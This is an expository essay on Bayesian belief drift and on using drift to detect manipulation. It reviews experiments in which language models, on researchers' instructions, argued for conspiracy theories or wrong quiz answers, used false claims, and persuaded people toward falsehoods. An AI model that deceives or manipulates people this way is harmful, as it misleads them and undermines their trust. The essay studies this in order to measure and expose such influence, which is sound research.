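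### Asking people where their beliefs will go

The martingale property concerns what a person expects her own belief to be later, so the most direct test is to ask her. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.3 might say that she has a 42% chance of ending at 0.5 and a 58% chance of ending at 0.155. Her forecast averages 0.3, which matches her current belief. Another person at 0.3 might think the two outcomes equally likely. Her forecast averages 0.328, so by her own figures she should already be more confident. The test works with one person and one claim, and the researcher doesn't need to know the true answer or the real frequencies.

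Bohren and Hauser work out what such forecasts add. They distinguish bias in what people expect to believe from bias in how they read evidence when it comes. They prove that a forecast and a way of updating fit a single Bayesian model under two conditions. The forecast must average to the prior. And the posteriors she thinks possible must be the ones that can really arise, with none missing on either side. Only one set of likelihoods will then fit, and the researcher can calculate it:

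chance of reaching a posterior if the claim is true = forecast chance × posterior ÷ prior

For the first believer, this gives 0.42 × 0.5 ÷ 0.3 = 0.7 for the favourable signal, so she has judged its accuracy correctly. The analyst can now measure the likelihoods that he could otherwise choose freely.

This settles a case that posteriors alone left open, that of the believer who moves from 0.3 to 0.6 after good news and to 0.155 after bad news. She is a Bayesian who has misjudged the source if she forecasts a 32.6% chance of reaching 0.6, but if she forecasts 42%, no likelihoods can make her updating Bayesian.

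People can pass the average test and still update badly. Someone who neglects her prior may expect to follow Bayes' rule and forecast a belief of 0.5 after good news, but then hold a belief of 0.6 when the news arrives. With two signals, this mismatch is easy to detect because she reaches a belief she had ruled out. It is much harder to detect when many posteriors are possible, and Bohren and Hauser note that one way of updating is then compatible with many forecasts. A researcher can address this by asking her in advance what she would believe after each signal, then comparing that forecast with her actual belief when the signal arrives.

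Bohren and Hauser cite an experiment by Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann (2022) that measured both kinds of bias. Participants learned about themselves from their past behaviour on a task that took effort. They interpreted this evidence without bias, but beforehand they underestimated how much they would learn. This error can leave the average of a forecast unchanged, because small expected movements in both directions can balance out just as large ones can. The spread of the forecast therefore matters as well as its average.

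The form of the question also matters. A person asked what she expects to believe next month may repeat what she believes today, and she will then pass the test however she reasons. It is better to ask how likely her belief is to fall in each of several ranges, and economists have devised ways of paying people for honest answers to such questions. Asking which signal she expects next may be even easier. According to *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Fudenberg and Lanzani (2026) have worked out when signal forecasts are consistent with Bayesian learning about a stable but unknown process.

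### Whether a rational person can foresee her own drift

People can foresee a drift in their beliefs without reasoning badly now. A woman who expects to forget half her evidence by Friday may sensibly predict that her confidence will change. The martingale property doesn't cover her case, because it applies to beliefs that change only by Bayesian updating. Dorst makes the more surprising claim that people can also rationally foresee a drift that comes from new evidence, if the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is rational to be unsure what to make of it.

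His main example is a word puzzle. A fair coin decides which string of letters and blanks Haley will see. If the coin lands heads, the string can be completed to make a word, as P_A_ET can (planet), and if it lands tails, the string can't be completed. She looks at the string for seven seconds and then gives her probability that the coin landed heads. When there is a word, she finds it half the time.

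On the standard account, she learns only whether she found a word. Her probability goes to 1 if she did and to 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 1/3 if she didn't. She has a 1/4 chance of finding a word, so her average posterior is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, and there is no drift.

Dorst objects that not finding a word is harder to interpret than finding one. The string may contain subtle hints that a word is there, and Haley should respond to them even though she can't always tell whether she has seen any. In his model, the rational posterior after a failed search is 2/3 if there is a word and 1/3 if there isn't, and she can't be sure which of the two applies to her. The average is then

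1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 7/12

or about 0.583. Haley can work this out before she starts, so she can foresee that her rational probability for heads will rise on average, although she is rational to put it at 0.5 now.

The drift also brings her closer to the truth. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25 if she doesn't search. If she does, it is 0.167 on the standard account and 0.083 in Dorst's model. This supports his claim that such evidence is worth having. He says it can be proved that people who satisfy the usual conditions for valuing information will break the martingale property exactly when they are rationally unsure what it is rational to believe.

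Critics reply that Dorst has not specified what Haley observes. If the hints affect her, they are part of her evidence, and she can assign them probabilities in advance. Suppose that when she fails to find a word, the string feels word-like 60% of the time if there is a word and 30% of the time if there isn't. Her probability that there is a word should then be 0.5 if the string feels word-like and 0.222 if it doesn't. Her average posterior, counting the searches that succeed, is 0.25 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.222 = 0.5, so the drift disappears. On this view, what Dorst calls ambiguity is an incomplete prior or an unclear description of the evidence, and someone who foresees a drift has reason to change their mind now.

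They add an argument about betting. Somebody could buy from Haley, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. After the search, he could buy a matching ticket on tails at whatever price she then thinks is fair. In Dorst's model, this second price averages about 42 cents. The buyer therefore pays about 92 cents on average for two tickets that together always pay $1, and Haley could have predicted this average loss. He loses money when there is no word, so he isn't guaranteed a profit on any one puzzle, but Haley will lose money over many puzzles.

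Dorst also applies his argument to politics. Nathan is about to form opinions on whether abortion is wrong and whether guns increase safety. He is 50% confident in each claim and sees no connection between them, so he is also 50% confident that they are both true or both false. But he knows that most people end up accepting both or rejecting both. Suppose he thinks there is at least a 40% chance that he will become 70% confident that both are true, and at least a 40% chance that he will become 70% confident that both are false. Then his expected confidence that they are both true or both false is at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%.

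The obvious reply is that Nathan should have seen a connection. If one party turns out to be right about abortion, it may be more likely to be right about guns. Dorst answers with a more general argument about covariance, which is the probability that both claims are true minus the product of their separate probabilities. For anybody who obeys the martingale property,

covariance now = expected covariance later + covariance between his later opinions

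Nathan expects his later opinions to be positively correlated, so the last term is positive. Dorst thinks it would be bizarre for Nathan to expect the claims themselves to seem less connected later. But if he doesn't expect that, the right-hand side is larger than the left, so he can't be obeying the property.

It is less bizarre than Dorst suggests. Suppose two claims rest on one witness's word. They are connected until we learn whether the witness is honest, and much less connected afterwards. If Nathan thinks people adopt a party's views because they have found the party reliable, he should treat the two claims as connected now and expect the connection to weaken. If he thinks they do it to fit in with friends, he foresees a change that isn't a response to evidence, and the martingale property doesn't cover it. Dorst needs a case between these, in which people respond rationally to political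 arguments whose force they can't fully judge.

Such cases may well exist, since nobody can list in advance every consideration that a long argument might raise. The critics are right about a reasoner who can say what she might observe and how likely it is. It is harder to show that a person with seven seconds and an ordinary memory is irrational for failing to do this. In practice, researchers can use evidence that people easily identify, such as the colour of a ball or the result of a medical test. Both sides agree that a rational person can't expect such evidence to move her belief in a particular direction on average. If the evidence is a book, a debate or a year at university, Dorst's argument could still defend a forecast that doesn't average to the prior.

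### What each test needs and can reject

| Test | What it needs | What it can reject |
|---|---|---|
| Average of prior ÷ posterior on the truth | Known answers, correct likelihoods, accurate posteriors and many independent signals | Overreaction or incorrect likelihoods, but seldom underreaction |
| Fall to a tenth of the prior on a true claim | Known answer, correct likelihoods and a claim chosen in advance | Extreme errors by one person; for a crowd, it also needs separate evidence |
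| Message about a person's own median | An honest and accurate median, and a participant who accepts the description of the sources | Bayesian updating, in favour of a preference for one answer |
| Average of a person's forecast of her own posterior | A considered forecast, and evidence she can identify when it arrives | Expectations that no Bayesian could have, whatever her prior or likelihoods |
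| Forecast for each signal, compared with the later posterior | The same, and a record of which signal she saw | Updating that differs from what she planned |

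## When drift points to manipulation

Drift can also be evidence about the source of people's information. Investors who grow more confident in a failing company may have reasoned badly, but the company may also have hidden its losses. Using drift to show manipulation is harder than using it to find a mistake, because the researcher also has to rule out bad luck and errors by the believers.

### What honest evidence forbids

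When people share a prior on many yes-or-no claims, see evidence of similar quality and have correct likelihoods, the drift formula implies that honest evidence can't move their average belief away from the true rate or past it, except by chance.

To have correct likelihoods, a person must know how the source chooses what to report. A lawyer who presents only the evidence that helps her client doesn't mislead jurors who expect this. They can ask whether her best evidence is any better than what a lawyer with a bad case could have found.

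Movement of average belief past the true rate is a sign of exaggeration. Suppose readers start at 0.5 on claims about new drugs, 60% of which are true, and believe that a newsletter's verdicts are 90% accurate. If they are right, average belief will rise to 0.564. But suppose the owner takes money from drug companies and endorses half the false claims instead of a tenth of them. Average belief will then rise to 0.692, well past the true rate of 0.6. This check is easy to evade, though. The owner could endorse up to 21% of the false claims, about twice as many as an honest newsletter would, without taking average belief past the true rate.

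The direction of movement is a simpler check, especially when every claim in a study is false. The true rate is then zero, so the researcher only has to check whether average belief rose. If it rose by more than chance would explain, people misjudged the evidence or updated badly. To call this manipulation, the researcher must also show that the source caused the mistake or took advantage of it.

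### Giving the source a side at random

Researchers can sometimes detect that a source has moved people away from the truth even if they don't know the true rate. They can have the source argue for a claim to some people and against it to others, assigning the sides at random. Apart from chance, both groups then have the same average prior and the same true rate. If average belief rises in one group and falls in the other, at least one version has moved average belief away from that rate.

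Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, used this design in experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that would comply with almost any request. Average belief started at about 55, rose by 13.6 points among people who heard the case for their theory, and fell by 12.1 among those who heard the case against.

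Honest evidence and correct likelihoods can't explain both changes, whatever the true rate. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so the case for them had moved people the wrong way. The truth did have one advantage that doesn't show in the averages. Belief moved by 40 points or more in the intended direction for 16% of those who heard the case against the theories, but only 7% of those who heard the case for them.

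The participants may have reasoned correctly. Suppose chatbots are normally right 65% of the time when they take a side. A Bayesian who gives a claim a probability of 0.5 should then move to 0.65 if the chatbot supports it and to 0.35 if the chatbot opposes it. If researchers choose the side by tossing a coin, she will still move 15 points in the direction the chatbot argues, because she relies on her experience of normal chatbots. The researchers caused her mistake about what kind of source she is dealing with.

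Asking participants whether the model was biased would not have exposed the problem, because they thought it about equally unbiased whether it argued for or against their theory. They also rated its arguments as stronger when it supported their theory.

In a later experiment, the researchers told the standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The case against the theories still lowered belief by about 11 points, but the case for them now raised it by only 4.6. Clearly false statements made up 5.9% of the model's checkable claims in support of the theories, down from 22.8% without the instruction. The 4.6-point rise may come from those false statements, or from true ones the model picked because they helped its case. Someone who mistakes these true statements for a fair sample of the evidence will become too confident even if she checks every one.

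### Dialogues about conspiracy theories

An earlier and better-known experiment tested only arguments against conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants explained their theory and the evidence for it, and some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to change their minds. The rest, the control group, talked to the model about something unrelated. Among those who discussed their theory, belief in it fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, the effect was still there two months later.

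The researchers included only people whose belief was at or above the midpoint of the scale, and most of the theories were presumably false. Choosing false claims would invalidate a test that expects no drift, but not this one, because honest evidence should lower belief in false claims. Belief did fall, but it would also have fallen if the model had persuaded people with invented facts, so the direction of drift is only weak evidence that the model was honest.

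Checking what the model told people gives better evidence. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the checked claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false. Semafor reports that the conversations did not reduce belief in real conspiracies, such as Operation Northwoods, a Cold War proposal to build support for a war with Cuba by committing terrorist acts against Americans. A model that could talk people out of any belief should have reduced belief in real conspiracies too. Comparing its effects on true and false conspiracy beliefs is the most useful way to judge the source, though probably few participants named a true conspiracy.

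*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two further experiments, with 2,193 participants, that removed one feature of the dialogues at a time to test how the influence works. The full version lowered belief from 80.5 to 69.6, a fall of 10.9 points. Belief fell by only 3.8 points when the researchers told the model to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, and by 11.6 points when they told it to inform people and not to persuade them.

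In the 2024 studies, participants believed they were talking to a neutral AI because the researchers had told them so. In one variation in the new version, some participants learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Their belief still fell by 9.1 points, which is not clearly different from 10.9, although the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points. The false description of the AI was probably not what made the dialogues work.

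The size of the change suggests that people may have updated their beliefs too little. A single signal of 70% accuracy would lower a Bayesian's belief in a false claim from 80.5% to 71.9% on average, almost as far as the whole conversation did. The evidence against many popular conspiracy theories is much stronger than one such signal. But a believer who distrusts official sources will give their evidence less weight, and a researcher can't say what the correct change would have been without knowing how much she distrusts them.

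### A quiz with known answers

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used quiz questions so that the truth was not in doubt. In their main study, 888 people each answered ten questions with two possible answers, and earned money for being right. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either a person who earned money for persuading them or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. They told quiz takers only that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful".

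A follow-up study used another model, DeepSeek v3, and a partly different set of questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column gives equal weight to the two kinds of persuasion.

| Persuader | Working alone | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer | Average with a persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
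| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 70.7% |

The human persuaders misled people on half the questions and helped them on the other half, and average accuracy did not change. A researcher who didn't know which questions were which would have found no sign of influence, but the influence is obvious when the two groups of questions are separated. People who knew that persuaders were equally likely to support either answer would have learned nothing from which answer their persuader chose, and honest arguments could only have moved them towards the truth on average.

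Accuracy is an imperfect measure, however, because it can fall when beliefs improve. Suppose everybody gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, so everybody chooses it. An honest signal that is right 70% of the time raises this probability to 0.778 for 70% of them and lowers it to 0.391 for the rest. The average probability rises to 0.662, but only 70% now choose the right answer. Deceptive persuasion lowered accuracy by 15 points, which is hard to explain this way when truthful persuasion raised it by 12. Still, confidence is a better test than choices. Quiz takers rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, so a researcher can calculate the average probability they gave to the right answer and compare it with the average for people who worked alone.

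People also learned about their persuaders. The share who followed Claude fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question when it argued for wrong answers, but showed no clear decline when it argued for right ones. Quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident of a right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude 60.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Some of this gap may arise because people who know more have this experience more often and need less help. But the gap was less than one point with human persuaders, so some of it probably reflects growing distrust of Claude. Drift that shrinks as people get to know a source suggests that they had misjudged its honesty, because a general inability to weigh arguments would fade more slowly.

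### Political opinions

Drift is harder to interpret when there is no right answer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with a language model. They told the model which position to argue for and measured agreement with that position on a 100-point scale. Across the conditions they tested, conversations moved people by 9.4 points on average. But agreement with a policy is not a probability, and two people can accept the same facts and still disagree about taxes, so no amount of movement in either direction would break the rules for honest evidence.

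The researchers therefore also used another language model to fact-check 466,769 claims. It rated 81% of them as accurate. Changes that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

The false claims may not explain why these models were more persuasive. The more persuasive models also made more claims of every kind, and once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate ones increased persuasion. They also told one model to make information up, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

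A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared language models with people, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The number of factual claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between the 13 conditions, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied (the correlation was 0.05).

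Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of how strong a case is, though their data can't confirm it. This habit would be sensible when talking to a person, who will soon run out of arguments for a bad position, but not when talking to a language model, which can easily produce arguments for either side. When the researchers limited the models to short messages at human speed, the models made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

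When the researchers surveyed people five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. A Bayesian who remembered the arguments wouldn't expect to drift back, but people forget arguments and hear other ones. The human persuaders' effect also faded at least as much, so the fading is not a sign that the models had deceived anyone.

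To apply the rules for honest evidence to politics, researchers would have to ask about facts as well as opinions. After a conversation about immigration policy, they could ask people how likely it is that immigration rose last year. If the conversation moved those probabilities away from the official answer on many such questions, that would be evidence of misleading influence, which a change in opinion can't provide.

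### Honest sources that look manipulative

An honest source can fail these checks if people misjudge how reliable it is. Suppose patients give themselves a 20% chance of having an illness, when 30% of them have it. They believe the hospital's test detects 90% of cases, but it detects only 40%. They correctly believe it gives a false positive for 10% of healthy people. A negative result lowers a patient's belief to 2.7%, and 81% of patients get one. Their average belief falls from 20% to about 15%, away from the true rate, although the hospital reports every result correctly. Too little trust can have a similar effect, as it did for the woman who suspected a promoter behind an honest source.

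To tell this apart from manipulation, a researcher needs to know what the hospital told patients about the test. If the hospital printed the correct figure and patients ignored it, the mistake is theirs. If it knew they overrated the test and kept quiet to avoid the cost of treating them, many people would call that manipulation, though the results and the drift are the same in both cases.

Honest evidence can also mislead by chance. Suppose a thousand doctors think a drug has a 50% chance of working, and all read the same honestly run trial, which has a 10% chance of pointing the wrong way. The drug works, but the trial suggests that it doesn't, so every doctor's belief that it works falls from 50% to 10%. The average belief has moved 40 points away from the truth, as will happen with one in ten such drugs.

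The remedy is to study many reports from the same source. If the source publishes twenty independent trials of this quality, about two will point the wrong way. Six or more would do so only about 1% of the time. Finding six would give a researcher reason to look at how the source runs its trials, unless the researcher had picked the source because of its failures.

A sincere advocate can look suspicious too, because she may plan to change someone's mind and succeed without deceiving him. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, describes a politician who can run a public trial of a policy before a bureaucrat carries it out. The bureaucrat works harder when he expects the policy to be better, but each improvement in his expectations adds less effort than the last. If he and the politician share a prior, no trial can make him work harder on average. But if she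 is more optimistic than he is, she can expect honest results to raise his opinion of the policy, by the same reasoning as in Kartik and colleagues' theorem. That may be enough to make the trial worthwhile for her. If she is right about the policy, his beliefs will drift her way because the evidence supports her.

### Influence that drift does not reveal

Lies can move people toward the truth. In the first experiment on promoting and opposing conspiracy theories, 11.8% of the model's checkable claims against the theories were clearly false. Belief in the theories fell, and most of them were false, so these conversations pass any test based on whether beliefs move toward the truth. The average of prior divided by posterior doesn't detect the lies either, because fabricated support for the truth pushes it below 1.

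Selective evidence doesn't always cause drift. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor designs an investigation that gets 60% of defendants convicted when only 30% are guilty, yet the judge's average posterior still equals her prior.

Yet half the people she convicts are innocent, and his investigation doesn't make her decisions any more accurate. Without it, she would acquit everyone and be right in 70 cases out of 100. With it, she convicts 30 guilty and 30 innocent people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is still right in 70.

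The drift stays at zero because the judge knows how he designed the investigation. If he hid the selection and she mistakenly thought the investigation was infallible, her posterior after an incriminating result would be 1 and her average posterior would be 0.6, double the true rate, and this drift would expose him.

The prosecutor in this example has to commit to an investigation and report the result. Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcome is the same if he publicly chooses how much to find out and then decides which verifiable findings to reveal, because the judge knows how much he has learned and can draw conclusions from what he leaves out. A real prosecutor might secretly run five tests and report only the most damaging result. The judge's beliefs would usually drift if she thought he had run only one test, but not if she correctly allowed for the selective reporting.

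### Process or effect

Whether the prosecutor manipulates the judge depends on the definition of manipulation. Some people define it as influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting errors in how they read evidence, even if they end up with true beliefs. Others define it as influence that leaves people with worse beliefs or decisions than they would otherwise have had.

Researchers make this choice when they label their experiments, often without discussing it. Liu and colleagues call persuasion toward the right answer truthful and persuasion toward the wrong one deceptive, so a persuader who invents a fact to support the right answer counts as truthful. Hackenburg and colleagues check individual claims and count a false claim as inaccurate whichever position it supports.

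The case for a process definition is that people have to decide whether to trust a source before they know if it is right. Someone who lies to support a true claim can use the same methods to support a false one, and the 0.05 correlation suggests that listeners won't notice the difference. On this definition, the model that used false claims to argue against conspiracy theories was manipulative. The unlucky trial was not, and neither was the prosecutor, because the judge understood exactly what the prosecutor was doing.

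A process can exploit people's errors without anyone intending it, which makes this definition harder to apply. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a program to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind, and had open-source models send the reply with the highest score. Persuasion rose by 2.3 points and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. Nobody had told the models to mislead people, but the program gave higher scores to the kinds of replies that had worked before, and some of those were false.

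Supporters of an effect definition can reply that what matters about manipulation is its harm, which researchers can measure without knowing anyone's intentions. But supporters need to say what they are comparing the outcome with. The prosecutor leaves the judge's decisions no worse than they would be with no investigation, but he causes 30 more wrongful convictions in every hundred cases than a full investigation would. Supporters also need a way to excuse the unlucky trial, which left a thousand doctors worse off. The natural way is to judge a source by its average effect over many occasions, but then a source that usually helps people could occasionally deceive them without counting as manipulative.

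The two definitions require different tests. To test for manipulation defined by its effect, a researcher needs known answers, a control group and many independent claims, and drift is the central measurement. The quiz comes closest to this design. To test for manipulation defined by its process, the researcher needs to know what the source said, knew and left out, and whether its influence depends on people misunderstanding it.

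One way to test whether a belief change came from misplaced trust is to tell participants they were misled. After a model had argued for conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them and had it correct its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This suggests that correction can work, but it doesn't show how much of the original effect came from misplaced trust, because participants heard new arguments at the same time.

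A cleaner experiment would randomise both which side the source argues for and whether people are told beforehand that a coin toss chose the side and that the source may invent evidence. Suppose the case for a set of false claims raises average belief by 13 points among people who weren't told and not at all among people who were. The influence then depended on a false picture of the source, which is deception if the source encouraged it. If belief rises by 13 points in both groups, the people who were warned are being swayed by arguments they have good reason to discount, and the source is exploiting a weakness in how they read evidence. The researcher should also check the people who hear the case against the claims, because a warning that protects others from false beliefs may make them so suspicious that they ignore good evidence and don't learn the truth.
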